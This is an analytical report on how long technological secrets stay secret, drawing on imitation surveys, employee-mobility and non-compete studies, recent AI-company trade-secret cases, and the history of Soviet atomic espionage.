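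A firm with eager, well-funded competitors gains more from hiding what it is working on than from hiding how its product works. If the innovator could hide its decision until launch day, the quick rival could not start before year 5 and would not launch until year 8.5, even if it then learned every detail immediately. The reverse is true for a firm whose competitors prefer to wait and see. Hiding the details for two extra years after launch would delay the cautious rival from year 9.5 to year 11.5, but it would do much less against a rival that had been working on its own design since year 2.

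Real imitators seem to fall between the two. The Flemish firms reported imitation an average of 19 months after launch, and most of the successful patented products in Mansfield's sample had an imitator within four years. The cautious rival in the example would have arrived later than that. Either many imitators started before launch, or they copied products that took much less than five years to develop.

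Development time makes a large difference. If details always leak a year after launch and copying always takes 70% as long as inventing, the lead over a cautious rival works out as follows:

| Time to develop the original | Wait for details | Time to copy | Total lead | Part of lead due to the wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 1 year | 3.5 years | 4.5 years | 22% |
| 2 years | 1 year | 1.4 years | 2.4 years | 42% |
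| 6 months | 1 year | about 4 months | about 16 months | 74% |

A rival that waits to learn how a product works loses most of its time on copying if the product takes years to develop. If development takes only months, most of the delay comes from waiting for the details to leak, and a firm that keeps its secret for a second year nearly doubles its lead. This assumes that the details of both kinds of product take equally long to leak, which averages across industries can't show.

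### When the knowledge is public

Knowledge that nobody is hiding also takes years to spread, so secrecy can't explain every delay. Adams, Clemmons and Stephan (2006), in *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?*, measured how long other organisations take to cite a scientific paper. The lag averaged three years between universities and between firms and universities, and 3.3 years between firms. The same method gave a lag of 4.8 years for the same firms' technology.

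These citation lags are much longer than the year or so that firms reported to Mansfield, but they measure something different. Before researchers can cite a paper, they have to read it, do their own work and publish the results. The lag is therefore closer to the time it takes to use knowledge than to the time it takes to obtain it. It also includes journal delays, which are unrelated to how fast a company could act.

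Adams and colleagues suggest that scientific findings spread faster than patented technology because scientists compete to publish first, though they accept that other explanations are possible. They also found that the lag for the same scientific field could be twice as long in one industry as in another. Publication delays and the size of firms' research operations accounted for much of the difference.

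New industrial methods can take longer still to spread. Mansfield studied important techniques in the coal, steel, railway and brewing industries, including the continuous mining machine and a faster way of rolling wide steel strip. After the first firm used a technique commercially, it generally took more than ten years for all the major firms in the industry to follow, though the slow firms had surely heard of the mining machine. How fast a technique spread depended on its profitability, the investment it required and how much firms in the industry spent on research.

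This supports the view that secrets matter less than the means to use them. But the ten years is how long it took for the last major firm to adopt the technique, and an innovator's lead ends when the first serious competitor catches up. Some firms imitated the innovator very quickly, and these tended to be the ones with the most to gain. Firms that spent more on research were also quicker to adopt technology from elsewhere. Mansfield compares research to a window on the outside world because it helps a firm notice and react to what others have done. A leak is therefore most useful to the rivals that were already closest behind.

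### Whether copying has sped up

American companies did begin sending new technology to their subsidiaries in other developed countries sooner. In the 1960s, only about 27% of the technology they sent was less than five years old. Between 1969 and 1978, according to Mansfield, about 75% was. These transfers were deliberate, not leaks, but they exposed newer technology to foreign suppliers, customers and job-seekers, who could then pass it on.

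The Flemish survey is the best check on whether leaks themselves have sped up since the 1980s, and it suggests that they have not. Czarnitzki and Van Criekingen had thought that digital technology might have made information travel faster, and were struck by how closely their figures matched the old ones. Their survey had 82 answers, from a very different group of firms, so it could easily have missed a moderate change, but it would probably have picked up a large one. If leaks had become three times as fast, the average time would have been about five months, but 90% of the firms that gave a time said it took at least six.

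Firms may also have changed how carefully they guard their innovations. In the early 1980s some people in the electronics industry said that companies were giving up on patents and hiding their designs instead, for example by sealing circuits in resin ("potting"). Mansfield asked firms about this and found no sign of it. Even carmakers, for whom patents mattered little, patented about 60% of the inventions they could have. By the mid-1990s, however, American manufacturers in most industries were relying on secrecy to protect new products much more heavily than they had in the early 1980s.

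Firms may have turned to secrecy because it had started to work better, or because leaks had become a bigger threat. If they were guarding their secrets more closely while outsiders were getting better at finding them out, the average time to leak could have stayed the same for decades.

### How far the figures carry over

Most of the products in these studies were ordinary, and the results might not hold for breakthroughs. Matthews expected rivals to imitate major innovations faster than minor ones because there is more to gain. The small study of about 20 innovations partly fits this. Mansfield reports that innovators tended to keep a smaller share of the total benefit when the innovation was important, and also when rivals could copy it cheaply. The minor rolling method may have lasted several years partly because few competitors thought it worth copying.

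In Flanders, firms that did more applied research and development reported more imitation than firms that did more basic research. Czarnitzki and Van Criekingen had expected this difference, because a rival needs more background knowledge to use basic findings. Firms that exported more of their output also reported more imitation. None of the surveys covers rivals backed by an intelligence service. The imitation study excluded illegal copying by design, and managers can report only the leaks they have noticed.

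A modern survey could avoid several of these problems by following individual projects rather than asking each firm for a general impression. For each project, it would record when the firm decided to pursue it, when it had a working result and when it launched. It would separately record when rivals learned that the project existed, how the product worked and how to make it reliably. It would also record how each piece of information got out, whether through a supplier, a conversation or an employee who changed jobs. The survey would need to cover software and other services as well as factories.

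The data also need to include secrets that have not leaked. A formula that has stayed secret for ten years should count as "more than ten years", just as medical researchers record that a patient still alive at the end of a trial survived for at least that long. Including such secrets would raise the average time to a leak and show how many secrets last.

The hardest step would be asking the rivals. Only they know when they first heard of a project, whether they had already started on something similar and how much the news helped. They have good reasons not to say, especially if they got the information improperly. Court records can supply some of this information, because both sides in a trade secrets case have to produce dates and documents, as they did in Harshaw's. But owners sue only when they have noticed the loss and think it is worth a lawsuit, so court cases are a poor guide to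 how often secrets leak or how long most of them last.

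## What knowledge leaves when employees change jobs

Most trade secret lawsuits in American courts involve a current or former employee. An employer can sue, as Harshaw's parent company did, when an engineer takes its formulas to a competitor, but not over the skill the engineer gained on the job, even if the competitor is paying for that skill.

### Secrets and skills

Before the Civil War, American judges generally presumed that workers owned their ideas unless they had agreed otherwise in a contract, and that employers owned only physical things such as laboratory notebooks and equipment. This began to change in the 1890s, as courts gradually extended employers' secrets to include what employees knew (Contigiani, Hsu and Barankay, *Trade secrets and innovation*, 2018). Some judges resisted, and in 1911 one court wrote that it had no power to make a man who changed jobs "wipe clean the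 slate of his memory".

Trade secrets are hard to separate from an employee's skill. An engineer who has run a furnace for three years knows certain temperatures that may be trade secrets and also has the skill to sense when a batch is going wrong. The engineer uses both at the next job, and may steer the new team away from an approach that failed at the old firm without realizing that this passes on information.

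Employers and employees may also disagree about who supplied the knowledge. Marx and Fleming, in *Non-compete Agreements*, quote a speech-recognition specialist with a doctorate and 20 years in the field. She guessed that a year and a half at one company had added about 2% to what she knew, yet the contract she had signed there kept her from using any of her expertise for a competitor. That 2% could still have been worth protecting if competitors lacked it.

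### Blocking the move

Many employers ask staff to sign a non-disclosure agreement, a promise not to reveal particular secrets. A firm can rarely tell whether a former employee is keeping this promise, but it can easily find out where they work. For this reason, many firms also use a *non-compete agreement*, in which the employee promises not to join a competitor for a certain time after leaving.

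In a survey of 1,029 members of an engineers' institute, nearly half said that an employer had asked them to sign a noncompete agreement. The usual term was one or two years. Only about three in ten had heard about the agreement in their job offer, and many first saw it on or after their first day at work.

Matt Marx also interviewed 52 patent holders in speech recognition. Of those who had signed a non-compete and then changed jobs, a quarter left the industry, which was much less common among people who had not signed. None of those who left had been sued. They left because they thought they might be, so much of the effect of these agreements doesn't appear in court records.

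Money can shorten the wait imposed by a non-compete or make it easier to bear. Nortel, a telecommunications company, paid Motorola $11 million to release an executive from one. When Vic Gundotra left Microsoft for Google, he spent a year working for neither company. A year like that delays the transfer of the old employer's information to the new one, and some of what the person knows is out of date by the time they start.

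A court can sometimes block an employee from taking a new job even if they never signed a non-compete. Under the doctrine of *inevitable disclosure*, the old employer argues that the person could not do the new job without using its secrets, even with honest intentions. According to *The Long Shadow Of Inevitable Disclosure*, courts apply the doctrine most often to senior executives and others who know time-sensitive information.

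The leading case concerned William Redmond, a PepsiCo manager who accepted a job in 1994 with Quaker, a rival in sports drinks. Redmond had no non-compete agreement and had promised Quaker not to reveal anyone else's secrets. The court still barred him from starting the job for about five months, until May 1995. It reasoned that he would have needed an "uncanny ability to compartmentalize information" to make decisions about Quaker's drinks without drawing on PepsiCo's plans.

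A five-month delay may have been long enough to protect pricing and marketing plans, which soon go out of date. It would have done little for Harshaw, whose method of growing crystals stayed valuable for years.

By 2010, courts in seven American states, including Illinois, Washington and New York, had ruled for the doctrine, while courts in nine, including California and Massachusetts, had ruled against it. New York's position later became unclear.

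### How often people leave

Fallick, Fleischman and Rebitzer (2005), in *Job-Hopping in Silicon Valley*, used a monthly government survey that asks people whether they still work for the employer they named the month before. Their sample included 2,972 college-educated men who worked in the computer industry between 1994 and 2001 and lived in cities with a cluster of technology firms. In an average month, 1.95% of them changed employers. Living in Silicon Valley raised the rate by 0.8 percentage points. If every man in an area had the same chance of changing employers each month, about 27% of those in Silicon Valley would have done so within a year, compared with 20% in the other cities.

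The legal scholar Ronald Gilson suggested that workers in Silicon Valley changed jobs often because a nineteenth-century California law makes non-competes unenforceable. Fallick and colleagues found some support for this. Computer workers in Los Angeles and San Diego changed jobs about as often as those in Silicon Valley, but California workers in other industries did not change jobs unusually often.

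But when they counted only moves from one computer firm to another, which were the most likely to carry secrets to a rival, Silicon Valley stood out and the rest of California did not. They suspect this is partly because official industry categories fit the technology firms of some cities better than others. They also found no statistically significant difference between California and Massachusetts, where employers can enforce non-competes, and they had no information on who had signed one. Their study is good evidence that people moved often, but it only weakly supports the idea that the law was the reason.

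The survey also gives a rough idea of how long a group of people who share a secret will stay together. About 0.9% of the men moved to another employer within the industry each month. If the members of a group leave independently at that rate, the chance that at least one will do so within a year is:

1 − 0.991^(12 × number of people)

| People who know the secret | Chance that at least one moves within the industry in a year |
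|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 5 | 42% |
| 10 | 66% |
| 50 | over 99% |

Not every departure leaks a secret. The industry category covers all kinds of machinery and electronics, so many of these moves would not have been to a direct competitor, and many of the people who left will have kept quiet. But if fifty people know a firm's secret, the firm can expect at least one of them to leave, so keeping the secret for several years depends on what people do afterwards. Aschenbrenner estimates that dozens of people at an AI laboratory need to know how to implement a breakthrough, which is a similar number.

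### What happened when Michigan changed its law by mistake

Comparing California with other states can't separate the effect of its law from the effects of its culture, industries or weather. A better test would be a change in the law in one state but not in others, which is close to what happened in Michigan in 1985.

Michigan had banned non-competes since 1905. In March 1985 its legislature passed an antitrust reform that repealed old statutes, including the one containing the ban. More than twenty pages of legislative analysis never mentioned non-competes. "We backed our way into it", a Michigan employment lawyer later recalled. Other lawyers soon noticed and wrote articles telling the profession that employers could now enforce these agreements.

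In *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Noncompete Experiment* (2008), Marx, Strumsky and Fleming followed 98,468 inventors who had patented before the change, either in Michigan or in ten other states they classed as not enforcing non-competes. They counted a move whenever an inventor's next patent belonged to a different firm. Job changes levelled off in Michigan while they kept rising in the other states.

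The size of the effect is uncertain. In this early draft, Michigan inventors outside the car industry became 19.8% less likely to move, relative to inventors in the other states. Marx and Fleming put the figure from the later, published study at 8.1%. The effect was stronger for inventors with highly specialised skills, who have few places to work except competitors.

Several of the comparison states, including Connecticut and Washington, in practice let employers enforce reasonable non-competes. The comparison can still work, because it mainly requires that their laws did not change at the same time as Michigan's. A bigger limitation is that the method tracks only people who patent, and misses any job they held between patents.

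An 8.1% fall in job changes would not buy much time. If departing staff were the only way for a secret to get out, and each departure carried the same risk, the average wait for a leak would grow by a factor of:

1 ÷ (1 − 0.081) ≈ 1.09

A secret that used to last a year would last about 13 months. The gain could be larger for the most important secrets, since employers have the strongest reasons to hold specialists to their contracts. The 8.1% is also an average over all inventors, including many who never signed a non-compete, so the effect on those who did is presumably larger.

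Png and Samila, in *Trade Secrets Law and Engineer/Scientist Mobility*, found that engineers and scientists changed employers 15% more in states where a court had ruled against the inevitable disclosure doctrine. The states may have differed in other ways, but the correlation suggests that a legal threat can keep some people from changing jobs even if few ever face it in court.

### Whether the knowledge goes with the person

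None of these studies shows that departing employees take anything valuable with them. Economists have mostly looked for evidence of this in patents, which cite the earlier patents they build on and so link one inventor to another.

Almeida and Kogut (1999), in *Localization of Knowledge and the Mobility of Engineers in Regional Networks*, traced citations to important semiconductor patents and the careers of major patent holders. In some regions, especially Silicon Valley, inventors who built on a patent tended to be near where it originated, while in other regions this tendency was weaker or absent. Almeida and Kogut link the difference to engineers taking their knowledge with them as they moved between local firms.

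Neighbouring firms might cite each other's patents simply because they work on similar things. Almeida's thesis, *The localization of technological knowledge in the international semiconductor industry*, accounts for this with a case-control method, comparing patents that cite an invention with similar patents that do not. If the citing patents come from nearby more often, similar work can't be the only reason.

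The thesis also found that knowledge of how to design chips spread locally, but knowledge of how to manufacture them did not. The citations are consistent with two explanations. One is that a single engineer can take a design approach to a new firm, while manufacturing depends on a whole team and its equipment. The other is that manufacturing knowledge does spread, but through equipment suppliers who serve the whole world, so it spreads no faster nearby than abroad.

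Patent citations are also an odd way to study secrets, because patents are public. They can show that people often need something beyond the published text and get it more easily from someone who was there when the work was done, as with the early cyclotrons. Secrets plausibly spread the same way, but a secret that reaches a rival leaves no citation, and a firm using stolen know-how has good reason not to reveal it in a patent. An engineer who changes jobs and then cites their own earlier patent may simply remember it better than other people's patents.

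Engineers can also pass on know-how without changing jobs, but the steelmakers von Hippel studied withheld anything vital when they traded know-how with competitors. An engineer who resigns takes the vital knowledge too, and the old employer gets nothing in exchange.

### Knowledge that comes in

A firm that loses an engineer can offset the loss by hiring a counterpart from another firm, but a rule that stops its own people from leaving usually stops other firms' people from joining. Michigan employers seem to have learned this by experience. According to the employment lawyer whom Marx and colleagues interviewed, they liked non-competes as a "hiring shield" but came to see that the agreements also deprived them of a "hiring sword".

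Johnson, Lipsitz and Pei (2023), in *Innovation, Inventor Mobility, and the Enforceability of Noncompete Agreements*, used every change in state non-compete law between 1991 and 2014 to measure the effect on invention overall. After an average-sized tightening, a state's inventors produced 16–18% fewer patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them. The decline lasted at least ten years. It was twice as large for patents that built on other firms' work as for patents that did not, as one would expect if fewer people were carrying ideas between firms.

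At least part of the decline in patenting was probably a real loss of invention, not just a shift to secrecy by firms that can keep their staff. Johnson and colleagues found that patenting also fell in drugs and medical devices, where firms patent nearly everything because competitors can easily take the products apart. Firms also did not report having more valuable trade secrets than before.

Contigiani and colleagues found a smaller loss from inevitable disclosure. Using records of 353,889 inventors from 1976 to 2003, they estimated that inventors produced 4–6% less, by a similar measure, after their state adopted the doctrine. They think a shift from patents to secrecy explains some of the drop. They found no evidence that inventors produced less because they mixed less with people from other firms. They favor the explanation that people who can't easily leave have less reason to impress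 outside employers. Both studies found a loss when employees were kept from leaving, but they reached different conclusions about whether reduced circulation of knowledge caused it.

The main argument for restricting job moves is that firms will spend more on research and training if they can keep the results. The evidence for this is mixed. Johnson and colleagues found that stricter non-compete rules raised research spending, but not by enough to make up for the lost invention. ScienceBlog reports that a study covering 34 years found no meaningful increase in research spending in states that adopted inevitable disclosure.

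All this is more relevant to the health of an industry than to the length of one firm's lead. A firm far ahead of its competitors has more to lose from departures than to gain from arrivals, because most recruits will know less than its own staff. If two firms are level, the exchange is roughly even. A state that tightens its rules could therefore prolong the leader's advantage while slowing the whole industry.

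### Lawsuits over AI staff

Most of the leading American AI companies are in California, where non-competes are unenforceable and courts have rejected inevitable disclosure. In April 2024 the Federal Trade Commission, the American competition agency, announced a nationwide ban on non-competes, but a federal court in Texas set it aside that August, before it took effect. The agency dropped its appeal in September 2025, which left the rules on non-competes to the states.

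Without these tools, an AI company in California has to rely mainly on secrecy agreements and lawsuits over particular secrets. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of seven counts of economic espionage and seven counts of stealing trade secrets. According to prosecutors, Ding began copying Google's files to a personal account in May 2022 and meanwhile built ties with technology companies in China. The files concerned the chips and software that run Google's AI data centres. Google did not discover the copying until December 2023.

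The verdict establishes that Ding stole the files and intended or expected the theft to benefit the Chinese government. Prosecutors did not have to prove that anyone in China built a better system with the files, so the verdict does not show whether anyone did. A non-compete would not have prevented the theft, because Ding was still working at Google when it began.

The other prominent dispute consists mostly of allegations. In August 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued its former engineer Xuechen Li, alleging that he had copied confidential files before leaving to join OpenAI. The next month it sued OpenAI, alleging that OpenAI was hiring xAI's staff to obtain xAI's secrets. OpenAI denied this. In February 2026 a federal judge dismissed the complaint against OpenAI but allowed xAI to amend it. An employer is not liable merely for hiring someone who has taken secrets, and xAI had not described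 wrongdoing by OpenAI itself.

Many lawsuits over secrets taken by departing employees end before anyone has to show that the new employer used them. Google sued Uber in 2017 over files that a former Google self-driving car engineer had allegedly taken, and the companies settled for $245 million soon after the trial began. The public never learned how much time, if any, the files would have saved Uber.

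AI companies probably lose more knowledge through what departing employees remember than these cases suggest. Copying thousands of pages leaves records on a company's computers, which employers use to discover the copying and as evidence in court. A researcher who remembers that one training method worked and three others failed leaves no such record, but may save a competitor months of experiments.

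Trade secret lawsuits don't necessarily increase when more employees leave. *Can You Keep a Secret?* found that after states banned non-competes, employers eventually filed fewer trade secret claims, even though people changed jobs more often. The extra moves may have done little harm, or employers may have found it less worthwhile to sue at all without a non-compete to enforce.

### Data that would show how much people carry

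Public career profiles show when many AI researchers change employers, but not what each person knew. Measuring that would require the companies' records of which projects a researcher worked on, which internal methods they could see, and when the company first got each method to work. It would also require knowing when the new employer started using the same method, and whether it had been working on something similar before the researcher arrived.

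The most useful comparison would be between two similarly experienced researchers who left the same company for the same competitor, only one of whom knew about a particular method. If the competitor adopted the method much sooner after hiring the one who knew, the difference would be a fair estimate of how much time the secret saved. If it adopted the method equally soon after either hire, it probably either gained general skill from them or would have found the method anyway.

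A competitor that has just decided to work on a problem will look for people who have solved it, so its progress after they arrive may owe as much to the decision as to the recruits. Researchers could separate the two effects by studying delays unrelated to the competitor's plans, such as a slow visa or a non-compete that keeps one recruit from starting for a year while another starts at once. Economists studying how scientific knowledge spreads have used researchers' unexpected deaths in a similar way.

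No company would hand such records to a rival, and few would publish them. An independent body could collect them in confidence from several companies and match the dates itself. It would also have to ask about staff who left for universities or other industries. Otherwise the results would cover only the departures that someone had already worried about.

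## The Soviet atomic bomb and what spying contributed to it

Historians know a good deal about when the Soviet Union obtained American atomic secrets and how much they helped, because Russia opened some of its archives in the 1990s and several of the Soviet designers lived long enough to give interviews. Companies seldom admit either about secrets they obtain from competitors. The United States tested the first atomic bomb on 16 July 1945. The Soviet Union tested its own four years and six weeks later, on 29 August 1949, even though spies had described the American design to Moscow before the American test.

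### What reached Moscow, and when

Physicists in several countries saw that a bomb might be possible soon after the discovery of nuclear fission, the splitting of heavy atoms, at the end of 1938. Some of the information they needed had been published. Rudolf Peierls, a German refugee working in Britain, published a paper on how to calculate the critical mass, the smallest amount of material that can sustain a chain reaction, although he had wondered whether he should. He and Otto Frisch then showed the British government that a bomb would need kilograms rather than tons of enriched uranium, which contains more of the type that splits most easily. The historian David Holloway explains in the Nuclear Museum's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018) that two Soviet physicists, Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton, used Peierls's paper to reach a figure of 10 kilograms. The German invasion of June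 1941 interrupted their work before they could publish it.

In July 1941 a committee of British physicists reported that an atomic bomb was feasible. The report reached Moscow by October, three months later, almost certainly through John Cairncross, a British official who spied for the Soviet Union. The Soviet leaders did nothing with it. The German army was closing in on Moscow, and Lavrenty Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected that information this good might be a trap.

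The Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing papers on nuclear physics and correctly concluded that the United States had a secret project. In April 1942 he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet one. Peierls, reviewing Holloway's history of the Soviet bomb in The New York Review of Books (1995), thought it unclear whether the letter alone would have changed anything. By then Stalin also had the British report and news of German work. In September 1942 he ordered research to resume, and the physicist Igor Kurchatov took charge of it. The effort was still small in 1944, when Kurchatov's laboratory had 100 people, including support staff, according to *Kurchatov Institute for science of the Great Victory* (Kovalchuk, Fedoseeva and Yatsishina, 2025).

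The most valuable information came from Los Alamos, even though Manhattan Project rules limited what each person could know, even there. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who had worked under Peierls in Britain, arrived with the British delegation in 1944. He told Moscow that plutonium made in a reactor had a serious flaw as bomb material, and that implosion could overcome it. In June 1945 he supplied a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. The Americans had settled the main features of the design only a few months earlier and did not yet know whether it would work.

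Fuchs was one of several sources. Theodore Hall, a 19-year-old American physicist at Los Alamos, offered his help to Soviet intelligence in late 1944 and also reported on implosion. David Greenglass, a technician there, provided rough sketches of parts. Alan Nunn May, a British physicist working in Canada, handed over a small sample of enriched uranium. The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Project* (2019) reports that historians had identified another spy, Oscar Seborer, whose role had stayed hidden for 70 years. Having several sources helped the Soviet government, which feared disinformation, because it could compare their reports.

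Within days of the bombing of Nagasaki, the American government published the Smyth Report, which identified the methods of producing bomb material that had succeeded. The Soviet Union printed 30,000 copies in Russian and sold them for five roubles each, according to Chernyshev (2025), a historical review by a scientist at the Russian weapons laboratory in Sarov.

The bombing of Hiroshima affected Soviet policy far more than the spies' reports had. In May 1945, after more than three years of intelligence, Kurchatov and Beria were asking for another 400 people. On 20 August, two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin set up a special committee and gave the bomb the highest priority in the country. The explosion also changed the physicists' plans. Khariton, who became the chief designer, told the journalist Andrew Higgins that his colleagues had been working on their own design and were reluctant to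 drop it for an untested American one. Higgins's *Cambridge man who led the Russian race for the bomb* reports that they chose to copy once they knew the American bomb worked.

### Why it still took four years

By the autumn of 1945 the Soviet Union had the design of a working bomb but no fissile material to build it with. Kurchatov at first promised a bomb in 1947, but Beria later had to tell Stalin that they could not meet that date.

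Uranium was the most urgent problem. Holloway told the Nuclear Museum that in August 1945 the Soviet leaders did not know where they would get enough of it. American troops had removed about 1,000 tons of uranium oxide from a part of Germany that was about to come under Soviet control. Khariton and a colleague found another 100 tons hidden in a German town and shipped it to the Soviet Union, which Kurchatov estimated brought forward the first Soviet reactor by a year. In 1946 prospectors discovered large deposits in the mountains of eastern Germany. By 1951 the project employed more than 600,000 people, about half of them searching for uranium or mining it.

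Chernyshev argues that an earlier decision to speed up would hardly have helped, because the Soviet Union had no uranium. This is probably right about the German deposits, which the Soviets could not reach until the war ended. The argument is less convincing for domestic deposits, since the Soviets found more uranium once they searched seriously.

Trained people were scarce too. At the end of 1945 about 140 Soviet physicists were working on nuclear questions and just over 100 specialists on the chemistry of radioactive materials. The government set up new university departments, which were producing 760 graduates a year for the project by 1949.

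The project then had to make plutonium, which required a reactor to turn some of its uranium into plutonium and a chemical plant to separate the two. Kurchatov's small experimental reactor started on 25 December 1946, and the first reactor built to produce plutonium started in June 1948. The production reactor soon had problems. Holloway recalled that the engineers had to shut it down for a year, but according to a Nuclear Museum history of the programme, it was working satisfactorily by the autumn of 1948. The shorter interruption fits better with a test in August 1949, because the reactor had to run for months to produce enough plutonium for a bomb.

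The dates suggest that plutonium production, not bomb design, determined when the Soviet Union could test:

- United States: first reactor December 1942, first test July 1945, an interval of 31 months
- Soviet Union: first reactor December 1946, first test August 1949, an interval of 32 months

The United States took 31 months to get from its first reactor to its first bomb test, and the Soviet Union took 32. The Americans had to invent a workable implosion bomb in that time, while the Soviet designers had a description of one from the start. If design had been the main obstacle, the Soviet Union should have been much faster. The comparison isn't perfect, because the Soviet Union had a weaker industrial base and had just lost some 27 million people in the war, and it might have taken much longer without help. But it was four years behind the United States at both points, so having the design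 did not help it catch up.

Soviet scientists still had a lot of design work to do after receiving the stolen plans. Khariton's team had sketches but not all the calculations behind them, and could not rule out that the sketches were false. "We had to repeat all the work done by the Americans," he told Higgins. Kurchatov could not tell most of his colleagues where his information came from, so he suggested promising lines of research at meetings and let them investigate. This gave him a reputation for remarkable scientific intuition.

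The United States was still far ahead after the first Soviet test. By the end of 1949, according to Chernyshev, American reactors had produced about 950 kilograms of plutonium and the Soviet Union had 19 kilograms. Khariton said that the first Soviet bomb used 6.5 kilograms. The Soviet plutonium was therefore enough for about three bombs, while the United States had 235 nuclear weapons.

### How many years the spies saved

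Histories of the project often say that spying saved the Soviet Union one or two years. Holloway's book *Stalin and the Bomb* gives a slightly higher estimate. Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995) reports his view that, by the best estimates, the Soviet Union would have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without any information about the American one, two or three years after its actual first test in 1949. He reasons that Soviet physicists already understood much about chain reactions before the war and later developed the hydrogen bomb independently.

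Khariton estimated that the stolen plans brought the test forward by two or three years. He knew better than almost anyone what his team had received and how they used it. He was also angry that former intelligence officers were claiming credit for the physicists' work, which gave him a reason to play down the plans' value. That makes his estimate more believable, though he was 89 and recalling events more than 40 years earlier. The Federation of American Scientists (1994), an organisation that atomic scientists founded after the war, put the saving at "about two years, according to some estimates", but did not say whose.

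If the spies saved between one and three years, the lag without them would have been:

4.1 years + (1 to 3 years) = about 5 to 7 years

Secrecy would then have provided between a fifth and two-fifths of the American lead. The rest would have come from the time the Soviet Union needed to find uranium, train people and build reactors.

This calculation depends on what "without spies" means. Without agents at Los Alamos, the Soviet Union would still have known about Hiroshima and could still have read the Smyth Report. If it had also had no agents in Britain, it might not have started its wartime laboratory when it did, and Kurchatov would have had less of a team in place in August 1945. Holloway's estimate is for a programme with no intelligence about the American bomb, while Khariton's mainly concerns the plans that reached him in 1945, so the two estimates may agree partly by chance.

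It is also hard to say how much time saved in one part of the project shortened the whole. If the Soviet designers would have finished a design of their own by the end of 1948, they would still have had to wait for plutonium until the middle of 1949, and the stolen design would have saved no time. Stolen information could bring the test forward only if it sped up plutonium production or prevented a delay after the plutonium arrived.

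Fuchs's warning about plutonium may have prevented that kind of delay. The simplest way to set off a bomb, which works with enriched uranium, is to fire one piece of material into another, as in a gun. But some atoms in reactor-made plutonium split on their own and release neutrons, which start the chain reaction too early. The bomb then blows itself apart before much of the material has reacted. The Americans discovered this in 1944, when the first reactor-made samples reached Los Alamos. They abandoned their plutonium gun, reorganised the laboratory around implosion and needed about another year to make it work.

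Soviet physicists had no plutonium to test when Fuchs told them about the problem of spontaneous fission. Without him, they might have discovered it only in late 1948 or 1949, when the production reactor began to produce plutonium. If they had then needed one or two years to develop implosion, they would have tested a bomb in 1950 or 1951, close to the usual estimates. But they might have found the problem much sooner in tiny samples from the experimental reactor. Flerov had helped to discover spontaneous fission in uranium in 1940, so they would have known what to look for.

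Two later Soviet achievements give a rough upper limit on how much time spying saved. In 1951 Khariton's laboratory tested a bomb of its own design, which he described as much smaller than the copied American bomb and twice as powerful. In the same year Soviet plants produced their first highly enriched uranium, which would have allowed a gun-type bomb even if the designers had failed to make implosion work. Neither achievement was fully independent of spying, because the team had learned from building the copy and Fuchs had also passed on information about enrichment. Even so, it is hard to believe that without spying the Soviet Union would have lacked a bomb much beyond 1952.

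Kurchatov, by contrast, wrote in a wartime letter quoted in Carnegie Quarterly that the intelligence let Soviet scientists bypass "many very labor-intensive phases of working out the problem". The Americans had explored several routes at once, and he could see which ones they considered worth the money. No one can say how long he would otherwise have spent on the wrong routes, and this may be the largest source of uncertainty in the estimates.

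### Britain, which had the people

British scientists had worked at Los Alamos with American permission, so Britain ended the war with people who had helped to design the bomb. They included William Penney, who later led the British weapons team, and Fuchs, who worked for the British atomic programme from 1946 until his arrest in 1950. Britain therefore had much of the tacit knowledge as well as the explicit kind. It tested its first bomb on 3 October 1952, more than seven years after the United States and three years after the Soviet Union.

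| | United States | Soviet Union | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reactor | December 1942 | December 1946 | August 1947 |
| First production reactor | September 1944 | June 1948 | October 1950 |
| First test | July 1945 | August 1949 | October 1952 |
| First reactor to first test | 31 months | 32 months | 62 months |

Britain's first reactor started only eight months after the Soviet Union's, but its first production reactor started more than two years after the Soviet one. The British government did not decide to build a bomb until January 1947. It was short of money, and an American law of 1946 had cut off further technical help. Stalin had told Kurchatov to spare no expense, and he could send prisoners to build the plants.

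The British case is good evidence that knowing how to build a bomb was not enough to build one quickly, but it doesn't show that the knowledge was worth little. Britain might not have tested a bomb until 1954 or later without its Los Alamos veterans, and the Soviet Union might have tested one before 1949 if it had had their help. Separating the effect of knowledge from the effect of effort would require comparing two countries that tried equally hard but knew different amounts.

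These cases support the conclusion that when a technology depends on a scarce material and on factories that take years to build, a stolen design cannot make the lag shorter than the time needed to build the factories. They don't establish a typical lag for other technologies. Bicron, which faced no such obstacle, matched Harshaw's crystal within months. A rival whose factories were already running when it obtained a secret would be in a position more like Bicron's than Kurchatov's.

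### Why American forecasts were so far out

American officials expected their monopoly to last much longer. Marginal Revolution's *Estimating when the Soviets could produce a nuclear weapon* (2010) lists some of their predictions. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, told Congress that the Soviet Union would need twenty years. The Joint Chiefs of Staff predicted the mid- to late 1950s, and only the Air Force got it right.

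Steury (2005), in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, traces the forecasts of the CIA office responsible for the question:

| Date of forecast | Expected date of the first Soviet bomb |
|---|---|
| October 1946 | Between 1950 and 1953 |
| December 1947 | Almost certainly not before 1951, and probably not before 1953 |
| July 1948 | Mid-1950 at the earliest, most probably mid-1953 |
| 24 August 1949 | The same |

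The last of these reports came out five days before the test. Over three years, the forecasts had become more precise but less accurate. British intelligence came closer, forecasting January 1951.

The analysts' main error was to conclude that a shortage of uranium would hold the programme back, whatever the Soviet scientists knew. Prewar geological surveys suggested that the Soviet Union had little good ore, and the United States and Britain had bought up most of the supply elsewhere. The analysts did not realise that the Soviet Union was already mining usable deposits in the Urals.

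CIA analysts had evidence that the Soviet Union might have more uranium than its known reserves suggested. An engineer at a chemical works in Bitterfeld, in eastern Germany, reported that it was shipping 30 tons of very pure calcium a month to the Soviet Union. The United States produced only three to five tons a year. Such calcium could turn uranium ore into metal, and nobody knew of any non-nuclear use for so much of it. The analysts calculated that the shipments were enough to make as much as 60 tons of uranium metal a month. But the known reserves could not support nearly that much, so they discounted the calcium report and relied on the geological evidence.

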